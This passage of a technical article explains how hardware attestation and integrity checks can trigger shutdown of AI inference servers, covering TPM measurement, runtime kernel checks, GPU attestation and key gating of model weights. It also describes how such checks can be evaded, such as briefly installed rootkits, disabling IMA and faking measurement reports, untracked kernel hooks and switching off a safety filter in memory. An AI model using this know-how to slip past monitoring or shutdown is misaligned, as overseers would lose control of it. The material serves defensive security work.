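# Hardware integrity checks as a shutdown trigger for deployed AI systems

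## What is an integrity-triggered shutdown, and what does it need?

An integrity-triggered shutdown stops a running service when the machine's software or firmware no longer matches an approved record. For an AI system, the service is usually inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. The record covers the firmware, operating system and serving software beneath the model, and in some designs the model files as well. Most of the technology comes from confidential computing, a family of processor features that cloud customers use to protect their data from whoever operates the machines.

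Suppose a company runs a chatbot on a rented cloud server. The server starts with the approved software, passes its checks, and users connect. Hours later, an intruder exploits a bug and rewrites part of the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls every other program on the machine. The intruder can now read what users type and change the replies they receive, while the chatbot looks the same from outside. Then a checking program takes a fingerprint of the kernel's system-call table, the list of entry points through which other programs request the kernel's services. The fingerprint differs from the one taken at start-up. A signed message reports the failure outside the machine, and a key server withdraws the decryption keys the chatbot needs. Users' client programs receive notice that the server is no longer trusted, and the service stops.

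*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that would produce roughly this sequence. They wrote it for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, together with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. They object that most systems check a workload once, when it boots, and assume that nothing changes afterwards. The design is still a draft. The project's web page, MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, set 31 August 2026 as the deadline for public comments, and an open-source reference implementation is still future work. The draft is weaker than the example in one respect, because clients can query the server's current status but the server doesn't have to send them an alarm.

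The example needs five parts, and the draft has a name for each.

| Part | In the example | In MITRE's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Something measured | The kernel's system-call table | Evidence that a "Measurement Data Gatherer" collects on the machine |
| A baseline | The fingerprint from start-up | A "Composite Reference Baseline" of platform values, which customers cannot override, and customers' own values |
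| A verifier | The program that compares the two | The "Appraiser", which returns PASS, ALERT or FAIL |
| A trigger | The rule that a failed kernel check ends trust | A fixed decision table, which leads to revocation by the "Enterprise Validator" |
| A means of stopping | The key server's refusal | Withdrawn keys, blocked traffic |

The check in the second row is useful only if the machine started clean, because its baseline is a fingerprint taken at start-up. Checking the running kernel therefore depends on an earlier check of how the machine booted.

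### Measurements and the register rule

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice here, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of code, configuration or data, recorded so that later changes can be detected. A matching hash shows that a kernel is the same one that was measured, but not that it is free of security holes.

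A server loads many components as it starts. Many machines fold their measurements into a few registers inside a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip or its software equivalent. Software cannot write a value of its choosing into one of these registers. It can only extend the register, by this rule:

new = H(old || measurement)

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean "join end to end". The register starts from a known value when the machine resets, and each new component changes it.

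In a toy version, every measurement is a two-digit number and H is the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. The firmware's measurement is 12, so the first step joins 00 and 12, and the remainder is 12. The measurement of the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, is 45. Joining 12 and 45 gives 1245, and the remainder is 81. The kernel's measurement is 83. Joining 81 and 83 gives 8183, and the remainder is 35. An approved start therefore ends with the register at 35.

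| What the machine loads | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware 12, bootloader 45, kernel 83 | 12 | 81 | 35 |
| Firmware 12, altered bootloader 46, kernel 83 | 12 | 82 | 38 |
| Firmware 12, kernel 83, bootloader 45 | 12 | 22 | 14 |

In the second row, one component differs by one digit, which changes the final value to 38 even though the kernel after it is genuine. The third row has the approved components in a different order and ends at 14. Order matters because each result feeds into the next step.

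The toy example also shows why the hash must be strong. If an altered bootloader left the register at 82, an intruder could look for a kernel that measures 80. Since 8280 also leaves a remainder of 35, the final value would look approved. With SHA-256, the same search is infeasible. The intruder also can't return the register to an earlier value without a restart, which begins the measuring again.

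Google Cloud uses these registers this way for its Shielded VMs, a type of hardened virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others). The register values identify the components of the latest boot and their load order, and the service compares them with a stored baseline. A register value alone shows that something changed, but not what. Machines therefore also keep a log of the individual measurements, and a verifier can apply the same rule to the log to check whether it produces the register's value.

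The register records what the machine loaded. In the opening example, the kernel was genuine when it loaded and changed later in memory, so every boot register would still hold its approved value. Detecting that change requires measurements while the system is running, which are harder to make.

### Roots of trust and trusted execution environments

Some component has to take the first measurement. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the usual arrangement. Start-up code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the kernel before starting that. Each layer is measured before it runs, and the measurement is stored where that layer cannot alter it, so a corrupted bootloader cannot falsify its own record. The TPM stores whatever values other components send it and inspects nothing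 itself.

Nothing measures the code at the bottom of the chain of checks, so everyone has to assume that it works correctly, along with the hardware and keys around it. Together these are the root of trust. Birkholz and colleagues use the term for components that a manufacturer has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, makes a similar point in *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), also a draft, which traces part of a machine's trustworthiness to design reviews, audits of the manufacturing process and physical security. However good the cryptography is, the checks ultimately depend on a judgement about how somebody designed, built and guarded a chip.

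The root of trust also holds a private signing key, which the chip's maker builds in so that software cannot read it. The maker publishes certificates for the matching public key, and anyone can use them to confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) also uses this hardware. It is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that hardware isolates from the host's operating system and operator. AMD, Intel and Arm offer versions for ordinary processors, and NVIDIA offers one for the graphics processors that run most large AI models. Bursell (2025), director of the field's industry consortium, explains in the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that data in a TEE is typically encrypted whenever it is off the chip. Other workloads and the machine's administrators cannot see into the TEE or interfere with it.

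A TEE isolates a workload from the outside but does not protect it from its own flaws. An intruder who exploits a bug in the serving software, as in the opening example, is already inside the TEE. A TEE also does not guarantee that a workload keeps running. Spina and colleagues place availability out of scope, since the host can end the virtual machine or deny it processor time at any point. An operator who wants to stop the chatbot therefore does not need an integrity trigger. The trigger is useful when the operator has not noticed the change, or has noticed and would rather keep the chatbot running.

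### Attestation: who reports to whom

Bursell illustrates the remaining problem with a story about a man called Phil. A customer asks Phil to run a workload in a TEE because she does not trust him to leave it alone. Phil says he has used one, but she cannot rely on his word because she does not trust him. Attestation lets her rely on the chip's signature instead. The chip measures the workload, signs the result, and sends it to a service that she does trust.

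Birkholz and colleagues give the standard vocabulary for this exchange in RFC 9334, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical specifications. They define roles, and one machine or organisation may fill several.

- The attester is the machine under examination. It produces evidence, a set of signed claims about its own state.
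- The verifier compares the evidence with reference values (the baseline) under a policy that its owner sets, and issues a result.
- The relying party uses the result to decide something, such as whether to release a key or accept a connection.

A shutdown depends partly on how the result of the integrity check reaches the relying party. In what RFC 9334 calls the passport model, the attester receives the result from the verifier, may keep a copy, and presents it to relying parties. A machine that loses its integrity after passing a check can keep presenting the old result until it expires. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the evidence to the verifier and gets the result directly. This removes the stale copy but requires consulting the verifier for each decision. In both models, the relying party distrusts the attester by default and grants access only after a satisfactory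 result. An unreachable verifier can therefore have the same effect as a failed check, provided that the relying party does not fall back on an earlier pass.

The verifier can run locally rather than on a distant server. Spina and colleagues place theirs inside the TEE or right beside it and export only the signed verdict. They do this partly because a thorough kernel check may cover gigabytes of memory, far too much to export every minute or so, and partly to keep the raw evidence private.

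A signature proves who produced the evidence, but not when. An intruder could record a good report on Monday and replay it on Tuesday. The common defence is a nonce, a random number that the verifier generates for a single exchange. The verifier sends the nonce, the attester includes it in the signed evidence, and the verifier checks that it matches. Monday's report would fail on Tuesday because it contains the old nonce. Signed timestamps are an alternative, but many TEEs have no trusted clock of their own.

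Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce shows only that a report was signed after the verifier generated the nonce, and that the claims in the report may be much older. A server could measure its kernel at nine o'clock, be compromised at noon, and at one o'clock return a correctly signed report with a new nonce and the nine o'clock measurement. Continuous attestation therefore has to repeat the measuring as well as the signing. Even then, the machine's state can change a moment after any report.

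Bursell warned that the word "attestation" is also used more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines it as technical assurances about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and transparency. Comparing hashes cannot provide these assurances.

### Attestation reports, and something else has to stop the machine

Attestation only produces a verdict, so something else must act on that verdict to stop the system. The Trusted Computing Group explicitly puts attestation, which informs relying parties, in one security layer and access control and enforcement in another.

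Google Cloud's tutorial *Automating responses to integrity validation failures* shows the same division in a deployed product, Shielded VMs. When a VM fails the boot comparison, the built-in response is to log the event and add an entry to a monitoring service. Customers who want the machine to shut down have to route those events to a small program of their own, which finds the failing machine and turns it off. The product supplies the measurement, the baseline and the verifier, and the customer adds the trigger and connects it to a means of stopping. Because the check compares one boot with another, it would also fail to detect the intruder in the opening example, who changed the kernel only in memory. A restart would load the genuine kernel again, and the comparison would pass.

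RFC 9334 includes a case where the relying party does the enforcing. Some malware prevents a device from rebooting, so its owner cannot install the update that would remove the malware. A watchdog timer in protected hardware can force a reboot into a known good state if fresh, healthy attestation results stop arriving, even if no failure is reported.

A changed measurement is one of several things that can trigger a shutdown. A person can order one for any reason or none, whether or not the software has changed, but somebody has to know that there is a problem. A monitor can also trigger one by flagging what a model writes or what an AI agent tries to do. Monitoring can catch a misbehaving model that passes an integrity check because it hasn't been modified, but it may well miss an altered kernel that copies users' messages without changing the model's answers.

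Public discussion often treats different kinds of shutdown trigger as the same thing. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* covered several different mechanisms under one name. OpenAI uses a behavioural trigger with a person in the loop. Its monitor reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. "Agent Kill Switch", from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets a human operator halt a request, an agent or a whole account. The article also covered a 2024 proposal for AI chips that would not run without a valid licence. Axios described none of these as responding to a changed integrity measurement.

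Integrity checks can overlap with behaviour monitoring. Spina and colleagues count some behaviour as evidence, including which programs start on the machine and which network addresses they contact, and compare it with a list of what the operator expects. A chatbot server that suddenly opens a command shell could therefore fail the check even if every file is intact. Most of this evidence concerns processes, as observed by the operating system, but their draft also lets an outside monitoring service look for statistical drift in the model's answers and report it as evidence. The draft leaves the format of those reports to a later revision.

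## What can be measured on the platform while a workload runs?

Most attestation describes a machine as it was at launch. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the code and data in its initial memory, and this launch measurement does not change while the machine runs.

An intruder can compromise a workload after launch without altering the launch measurement. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that Linux inside a TEE is as vulnerable as it is outside one to malicious inputs and to rootkits, a type of malware that hides in the kernel. An insider may not need to exploit a bug. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) note in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, which many clouds use to manage programs across large numbers of machines, can open a command session inside a confidential VM and act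 there with full privileges.

Spina and colleagues wrote their framework to close this gap. It lists the evidence that a machine should produce throughout a workload's life and lets system builders choose the tools. Version 0.9.6, dated May 2026, is a specification and includes no tests of a working system. Two of the three organisations behind it have a commercial interest in the subject. According to MITRE, Fr0ntierX develops a confidential computing platform called Polaris, and Invary provides technology for checking the integrity of a running kernel. The most thorough kernel check in the draft calls for a specialised service of the type Invary provides. The requirement may well be sound, but independent tests would be better evidence of what such a service can detect than the draft's description.

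The draft sorts evidence into three layers, called platform, image and runtime.

| Layer | Evidence | Where it comes from | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Boot measurements, firmware and security versions, debug setting | The processor's security hardware and the TPM | Mainly at boot |
| Image | Fingerprints and signatures of software packages, log of programs and libraries loaded at boot | A measuring program inside the TEE, and the Linux kernel | At boot and when packages start or change |
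| Runtime: kernel | System-call table, interrupt table, list of kernel modules, deeper memory structures | Small monitoring programs in the kernel, or a specialised checker | At regular intervals, by default every minute |
| Runtime: applications | Newly loaded programs, process starts, outgoing connections, patterns of system calls | The Linux kernel and monitoring programs in it | At the same intervals |

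Operators can choose how many of the three layers to adopt. The draft's "Hardware" profile covers only the platform, "Workload" adds the image, and "Full" adds the runtime layer. A service could therefore follow the framework without anyone checking its running kernel, although it would have to publish which layers are active.

### Before the workload starts: platform and image

Platform evidence begins with the processor's signed report, which contains the launch measurement and version numbers for the firmware and the microcode, the low-level instructions built into the processor. A verifier needs the version numbers because old firmware can be genuine and still have a known security hole. If an attacker reinstalls such a version, its hash may match one that the manufacturer once approved, so under the draft, the verifier rejects anything below a minimum version. The report also shows whether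 debug interfaces have stayed disabled since boot.

The image layer covers the software inside the TEE. Operators usually deliver this software in containers, packages that bundle a program with the libraries it needs. The verifier compares each container's SHA-256 fingerprint with an approved list and checks the publisher's signature. If an intruder added a container next to the chatbot, it would fail this check because its fingerprint is not on the list.

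A container's fingerprint identifies the package, but not which files the machine later loads. Linux can record those files with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files as programs use them. A policy sets which files IMA hashes and on which operations, such as reading or executing. IMA can extend a TPM register with each hash, and it can refuse to run a file with the wrong hash. Administrators can add rules to the policy while the machine is running, but new rules cannot override earlier ones.

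If an intruder copies a data-stealing program onto the chatbot's server and runs it, IMA will record a hash that is missing from the baseline. It will record nothing if the intruder instead injects code into a running program, since no file is loaded.

IMA is also less useful for AI services than for much other software. Developers often write inference systems in Python, and a separate program called an interpreter runs the code. IMA can hash the interpreter, but Spina and colleagues warn that it may miss scripts that load dynamically and code that the system generates as it runs. They recommend also monitoring how such programs behave, and suggest keeping a chatbot's standing instructions and content filters in separate files so that IMA can measure each one. Hashing model files at boot is slow because they can exceed 100 gigabytes, so the draft uses another method to check them, described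 in the next section.

### While it runs: the kernel and the applications

Of the three layers, only the runtime layer regularly checks for changes after start-up. Its basic kernel check hashes the system-call table, which the intruder altered in the opening example, and the interrupt descriptor table, which lists the routines the processor runs when a device signals it or an error occurs.

The check also compares the loaded kernel modules, which are code that can be loaded into the kernel while it runs, with an approved list. Some rootkits evade this by editing the kernel's records, for example to hide a module or process. Detecting these rootkits requires checking whether the kernel's data structures fit together as they should. Simpler tools read a few structures through eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel.

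Linux also has tracing features that let a privileged user attach extra code, called a hook, to almost any kernel function. Engineers use hooks to find faults, but an intruder could use one to copy data or redirect a function without changing either table or the module list. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel checks listed in their draft do not detect these hooks. To detect them, operators must list the active hooks and compare them with the expected ones. The draft recommends this step, but operators may skip it if they disclose the omission. A server can therefore pass the kernel check without having been checked for hooks.

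The monitoring programs that check an application's process starts and outgoing connections can also compare each process's system calls with its usual pattern. An intruder who keeps to the expected behaviour will not trigger an alarm. The programs also do not read the data sent over permitted connections, so an intruder could hide stolen text in ordinary-looking traffic. One known method is to encode the text in the domain names that the machine looks up.

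Some attacks change only data. In the draft's example, an intruder alters the value in memory that marks a user as an administrator, without starting a new program or changing the kernel or its tables. Spina and colleagues treat such attacks as application failures and put them out of scope. The equivalent for a chatbot could be an intruder changing a setting in memory to turn off a safety filter. Hashing the configuration file at start-up would not reveal the change, because the file on disk is still correct.

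### Snapshots and logs

A hash of the system-call table shows the kernel's state only at the moment of measurement. If the checks run at the start of every minute, an intruder could install a rootkit at 12:00:10, copy some users' messages and remove the rootkit at 12:00:50, and the hashes taken at 12:00 and 12:01 would both be normal.

A log can preserve evidence of an intrusion like this one. If the rootkit arrived as a file that IMA's policy covers, IMA hashed it on loading and extended the TPM register. Removing the rootkit does not undo that step, and if the intruder deletes the entry from the log, the log no longer matches the register.

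Logs contain only the events that someone chose to record. An exploit that writes directly into kernel memory without loading a file leaves no entry in IMA's log, but a snapshot can still find the change if it persists until the next check. An intruder who controls the kernel can also stop IMA from recording anything further. Using both methods partly covers the gaps in each.

A brief compromise can do lasting damage if it exposes a secret. An intruder who copies the key that signs attestation reports could keep signing false reports after the rootkit is gone. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend keeping that key inside the TPM and never in ordinary memory.

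The order of the measurements also matters. Thomas and colleagues' rule is to measure each component before anything that depends on it. If the checker hashes a configuration file before inspecting the kernel, an intruder who already controls the kernel can show the checker a clean copy of the file, put the altered version back, and repair the kernel just before its inspection, so that both checks pass. If the kernel inspection comes first, the intruder has to wait for it to finish, then corrupt the kernel again before the checker reaches the file. They expect this to be much harder, since repairing a kernel is usually quicker than breaking into one.

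### Layered attestation in practice

Thomas and colleagues built and tested a system like this, and it is the best available evidence on whether measurement at several layers works. It is not fully independent of the draft framework, because Perry Alexander, Joshua Guttman and Paul Rowe are authors of both. It is also not an AI system. The main test machine passed email from a restricted network to a more open one, through four programs that received, rewrote, filtered and sent each message.

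The design begins with boot measurements in a TPM. The TPM signs attestation reports only if its registers show that the machine booted with the approved kernel and security policies. IMA prevents altered programs from starting. SELinux, a Linux access-control system, limits which files and programs each process can reach. The Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM) inspects the running kernel whenever a verifier requests a report.

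The researchers altered each measured boot component, one at a time, and the TPM withheld the signing key every time. They inserted a malicious kernel module, and the next LKIM measurement revealed it. They also swapped each mail program for a malicious version, and the attestation detected every swap they had left in place.

In the one attack that succeeded, the researchers showed that with control of the kernel they could disable IMA. An intruder could then replace the measuring tools with dummies that always report good results. Their threat model had excluded attackers who knew this much about the checks. The section on deceiving the trigger discusses this weakness further.

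Running an attestation every 15 seconds reduced the number of requests the machine processed in ten minutes by 1.3%, from 84,060 to 82,956. Each attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, of which LKIM accounted for 5.05. On that hardware, a rootkit that came and went within a few seconds could go undetected even if the checks ran back to back. The researchers used a software emulator instead of a physical TPM, so the timings might differ on a production machine.

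It is less clear that the design would work for a chatbot. Apart from the kernel, Thomas and colleagues did not inspect the memory of any running program. They avoided having to by starting a new process for every message, so that a malicious email could corrupt only the process that handled it. An inference server normally keeps a large model loaded and serves many users from the same long-running process, and restarting it for each request would be very slow. By the researchers' principles, a long-lived program that handles untrusted input needs its memory rechecked as it runs. They describe that work as delicate because the checker has to fit the program's source code.

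### Measuring what goes into the program

A checker can record everything that enters a program instead of inspecting the program's memory. *EXIA*, a system that Huang, Kao and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, takes this approach. It is based on the observation that attacks which corrupt a program's memory, including those that change only data, begin with an unexpected input.

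In EXIA, a measuring component runs inside the TEE at a higher privilege level than the application. It hashes each input before passing it on and adds the hash to a running measurement that also reflects the order of the inputs. The user receives this measurement with each answer, and the user's software calculates the expected measurement from the queries the user sent. If the two values differ, the application received something other than those queries, and the user should not trust the answer. The measurement is a log in the sense used above, so an intruder cannot later erase an input from it.

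EXIA works only when the user knows all the inputs. It suits a training run on a public dataset, a private service with a single user, or a group whose members are willing to share their inputs with one another. It does not suit a public chatbot, because users cannot see each other's prompts. EXIA also does not prevent a legitimate input from triggering a bug, which Huang and colleagues treat as a reliability problem, not a security problem.

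They built prototypes on AMD's TEE and on Penglai, a research TEE for processors with the open RISC-V design, and report that EXIA withstood two demonstration attacks. The AI workloads in their tests were small by current standards. Training a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters took 0.47% longer. For inference, the overhead was between 0.53% and 2.58% on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. On the smaller LeNet-5, it ranged from 1.15% to 18.30%, depending on how many inputs the system processed at once. These results suggest that hashing inputs can add little overhead, but they are weak evidence about the overhead for a large language model spread over several GPUs.

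### The cost of confidential mode on GPUs

Graphics processors (GPUs) sit outside the main processor and its TEE. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the TEE's protection to the GPU. It encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs that work together. The encryption slows some workloads considerably and others hardly at all.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads on one server with the protection on and off. Both authors work at the company Confidential.ai. The server had eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and used Intel's TEE for the main processor. Tokens in the table are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

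| Workload | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| The same model and request lengths | 8 | About 3% less output |
| The same model, with 256 tokens out | 8 | 14.4% less output |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified serving software | 1 | 1.2% median, 6.5% at worst, over ten combinations of request lengths |
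| Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 1 | 34% to 39% less output |
| Training two models of about 40 billion parameters | 8 | 11% to 24% more time per step |

Most of the variation comes from communication, because the GPU's calculations run at almost the same speed in confidential mode. Standard serving software copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU is already working on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish, which accounts for the large loss on Qwen3-8B. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of this slowdown by moving the copying to a separate thread. With several GPUs, encrypted traffic between them causes a further slowdown that software cannot remove. The effect is greatest while the model processes the prompt, so the relative slowdown is smaller when answers are long.

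Schambach and colleagues measured much larger losses on an H200, a GPU from NVIDIA's previous generation. Running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on short requests (128 tokens in and 128 out), they lost 62.8% of throughput with one request at a time and 35.0% with 64. The hardware, software and request lengths all differ between the two studies, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the gap. The 1.5% to 3% figures probably show what a carefully tuned service can achieve rather than what an operator gets by just switching the mode on.

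The Blackwell benchmark does not include the overhead of attestation itself. Thomas and colleagues measured repeated attestation, but on a mail filter without a GPU, so adding their 1.3% overhead to the GPU figures would be a guess.

### What a GPU's signed report covers

A GPU in confidential mode can also produce its own attestation report. Schambach and colleagues describe the process for NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200:

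1. A verifier inside the confidential VM sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU returns a report that contains its measurements and the nonce. It signs the report with a key that it created at boot, and a permanent identity key inside the chip vouches for that key.
3. The verifier checks the certificates and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
4. The report identifies the GPU's driver and its VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference measurements for those versions.
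5. It compares every measurement in the report with the reference values. If they all match, it accepts the GPU as being in the expected state.

The check relies on NVIDIA both as the maker of the chip and as the operator of online services. The main processor's report can require less trust, because a verifier can check it using only the manufacturer's published certificates. Spina and colleagues want operators to disclose such differences so that relying parties can decide which services to trust.

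The two reports also have to belong together, or an attacker could present a genuine report from the chatbot's main processor alongside one from a healthy GPU in another machine. To prevent this, the draft recommends calculating the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's, such as the verifier's random challenge and a hash of the public key that secures the user's connection. The verifier can repeat the calculation to confirm that both reports were produced for the same request. A server with eight GPUs has to produce eight GPU reports, and if any of them fails, the whole machine fails. This part of the draft is guidance and not yet a requirement, because vendors' methods differ and are still changing.

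A valid GPU report shows that the chip is genuine, that its firmware and driver match approved versions, and that confidential mode is on. It doesn't identify the programs the GPU is running or the model in its memory, so a GPU with approved firmware can run an altered model and still produce a valid report. It also doesn't show that any calculation was correct.

Watching the GPU's behaviour could in principle fill part of this gap, as monitoring does for ordinary programs. Spina and colleagues mention patterns of memory access as possible evidence, but GPU makers have not yet agreed on a standard way to report them. Confidential mode also makes monitoring harder. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's tools for tracing GPU activity are disabled in that mode by design, because their output could leak the data the mode protects.

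## Can the hardware tell that the model or its computation has changed?

A GPU's attestation report does not cover the model in its memory, so detecting an altered model requires other checks, most of which run while the model loads. A model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, are stored as an encrypted file. The server copies this file into the TEE, decrypts it, sends the weights to the GPU and uses them to answer requests.

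| Where the weights are | What could reveal a change | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file in storage | A tag that the TEE checks while decrypting | An older model, validly encrypted under the same key |
| Decrypted copy in main memory | A fresh hash, if anyone calculates one | Changes by an intruder inside the TEE |
| On the way to the GPU | The encryption on that link, if it includes a tag | Changes made before the data entered the link |
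| GPU memory | Error-correcting memory, for small faults | New values that a program writes in the normal way |
| In use | Records of the program's path, or unusual outputs (both research prototypes) | Altered weights that still give plausible answers |

### Checking the weights during decryption

Encryption hides data but does not always reveal tampering. With some common methods, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted file without causing an error. Authenticated encryption detects such changes by adding a tag, a short value calculated from the encrypted data and a secret key. The decryption software recalculates the tag and rejects the file if the two values differ.

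A toy version of AES-GCM, a widely used method, shows how the tag works. Suppose the encrypted file has two blocks, c₁ and c₂, and the key produces two secret numbers, r and s, with a new s for every file. The tag is:

tag = remainder of (c₁ × r² + c₂ × r + s) after division by 97

Let r be 7 and s be 20. For blocks 12 and 45, the sum is 12 × 7² + 45 × 7 + 20 = 923, and the tag is 50, the remainder after dividing by 97. If an attacker changes the 12 to 13, the sum becomes 972 and the correct tag becomes 2. If the attacker instead swaps the original blocks, the correct tag becomes 78. Without r and s, the attacker can only guess the new tag, with one chance in 97 of being right. AES-GCM normally uses 128-bit tags, which make a correct guess extremely unlikely.

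Spina and colleagues choose this method for model weights to avoid the delay of hashing them at boot. A processor that hashes two gigabytes per second would need 50 seconds for a 100-gigabyte file. Calculating the tag also means processing every byte, but the server has to decrypt the whole file anyway, so the check adds little time.

The draft describes the protection as equivalent to hashing, which is true only against an attacker who doesn't have the key. Someone with the key can encrypt a different model and give it a valid tag, whereas SHA-256 has no key that would help anyone find a second file with the same hash. An outdated version of the model would also pass the check if the company had encrypted it under the same key.

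The draft closes much of this gap with two further measures. It recommends recording a digest of the weights as attestation evidence, so that a verifier can tell two validly encrypted models apart. It also has the verifier check the publisher's signature on a list that covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model processes. Altering the tokenizer could change the chatbot's answers even if the weights stayed the same.

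AES-GCM can safely encrypt only about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so software must split larger files into pieces, each with its own tag. The tags must also cover each piece's position, or an attacker could swap two valid pieces undetected. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, warns that model weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's safe limits, especially if a company encrypts many models with the same key.

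### Withholding the key until the machine passes

The tag check depends on the software that performs it. An altered program could ignore a mismatch or leak the weights after decrypting them. Key gating addresses this by keeping the decryption key away from any machine that has not passed attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design works as follows:

1. A key server outside the machine holds the decryption key, while the encrypted weights sit in ordinary storage.
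2. The program in the TEE opens a secure connection to the key server.
3. It sends a signed attestation document, which includes a public key that it created for this exchange.
4. The key server checks the document, encrypts the decryption key with that public key, and sends it back.

Only the TEE has the matching private key, so the host can relay the reply without being able to read it. If someone has modified the serving software, its measurement will differ from the approved one, and the key server will not send the decryption key the machine needs to use the file.

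NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the same work among several organisations. The model provider encrypts the weights and decides which measurements to accept. A key-release authority stores the reference values and applies the provider's policy. The platform operator runs the machine but never sees the keys or the decrypted weights. In the version for containers, NVIDIA requires evidence about the hardware, the virtual machine, its runtime policy and the GPU before the service releases a key. Both companies' documents are reference designs, and neither reports a test in which a key server refused a tampered machine.

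The location of the key server determines who could defeat the check. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient option, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account could edit the release policy and decrypt the weights. The same access would let the attacker approve altered serving software. Running the key server on the owner's own machine means the check doesn't depend on the cloud account, but the owner has to build a secure key server and check attestation documents correctly. The key server can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report on securing model weights as effectively requiring this for the most dangerous models, though it is harder on TEEs that lack permanent storage.

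Release policies also need updating, for the same reason that verifiers reject outdated firmware. If the key server still accepts an old version of the serving software with a known security hole, an attacker could start that version, pass attestation, and use the hole to reach the decrypted weights.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load weights. This makes theft harder, but it would not suit a shutdown system that requires machines to renew their access every few minutes.

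### After the weights are in memory

The tag and the key server's check are both verified only when the model is loaded. If an intruder later exploits a bug in the serving software and overwrites some of the weights in memory, the encrypted file stays the same, so its tag is still valid. The key server has already released the key, and a new attestation report can still show the approved firmware, files and operating system.

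NVIDIA acknowledges that its design does not protect against vulnerable inference code inside the confidential virtual machine. Spina and colleagues' runtime checks monitor how the inference program behaves but do not reread the weights. An intruder who overwrote the weights might trigger a check by opening an unexpected connection, but the checks would not detect the changed weights.

In one of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's designs, only the GPU holds the decryption key, and the rest of the server passes along encrypted data it cannot read. This reduces the number of places where the decrypted weights could be altered. In their other design, the main processor's TEE decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU, temporarily leaving a readable copy in main memory. Decrypting only on the GPU avoids that copy, but a faulty or hijacked program on the GPU could still alter the weights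 there.

### Prompts, filters and generated code

In Spina and colleagues' draft, the baseline also includes hashes of the files that hold a chatbot's content filters and system prompt (its standing instructions). If someone deletes one safety instruction from the system prompt, the weights stay the same but the file's hash changes and the check fails.

Developers sometimes write safety rules directly into the application's code. The container's fingerprint then covers the rules, but it also changes with every routine software update, so a changed fingerprint cannot show whether a safety rule has changed. Storing the rules in a separate file and hashing that file avoids this problem. However, a bug could still cause the program to ignore the approved file, and the file's hash would not reveal a later change to the copy in memory.

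Many chatbots also search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The draft covers this with a signed list of approved databases and, for document collections, their hashes. A monitor checks that the program contacts only the listed sources. But if an approved database is still being updated, someone could change its contents after approval, and the connection would still look normal.

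IMA has difficulty with Python because of how Linux loads programs. When Linux starts a compiled program, the kernel loads the file as code, so IMA has a clear point at which to hash it. A Python interpreter instead opens its script much as it would any other file, so a policy that hashes only executed files will miss the script. A policy that hashes every file the program reads would also record temporary files and logs, whose hashes nobody can predict. Code that a program downloads or assembles directly in memory may never exist as a file for IMA to hash.

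AI software is often designed to generate new code while it runs. For example, frameworks such as PyTorch can use just-in-time compilation to create machine instructions for the GPU. File checks can cover the compiler that produces these instructions, but not the instructions themselves.

### Recording the path through a program

A different approach checks which instructions run. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that follows a workload across the main processor and the GPU. The prototype extends control-flow attestation, which records the path a program takes and compares it with a map of permitted paths. Five of the paper's six authors work at NVIDIA.

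The map divides a program into blocks of instructions that run from start to finish without branching, with lines showing which block may follow which. For example, if function A calls function B, B should return to A when it finishes. An attacker can sometimes use a memory bug to overwrite the stored return address and send the program elsewhere. Earlier research had shown that this works on GPUs too. The attack doesn't change the program file, so its hash still matches.

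WarpGuard makes three kinds of records:

- On the main processor, it records each block that a thread enters. A thread is one sequence of instructions, and many can run at once.
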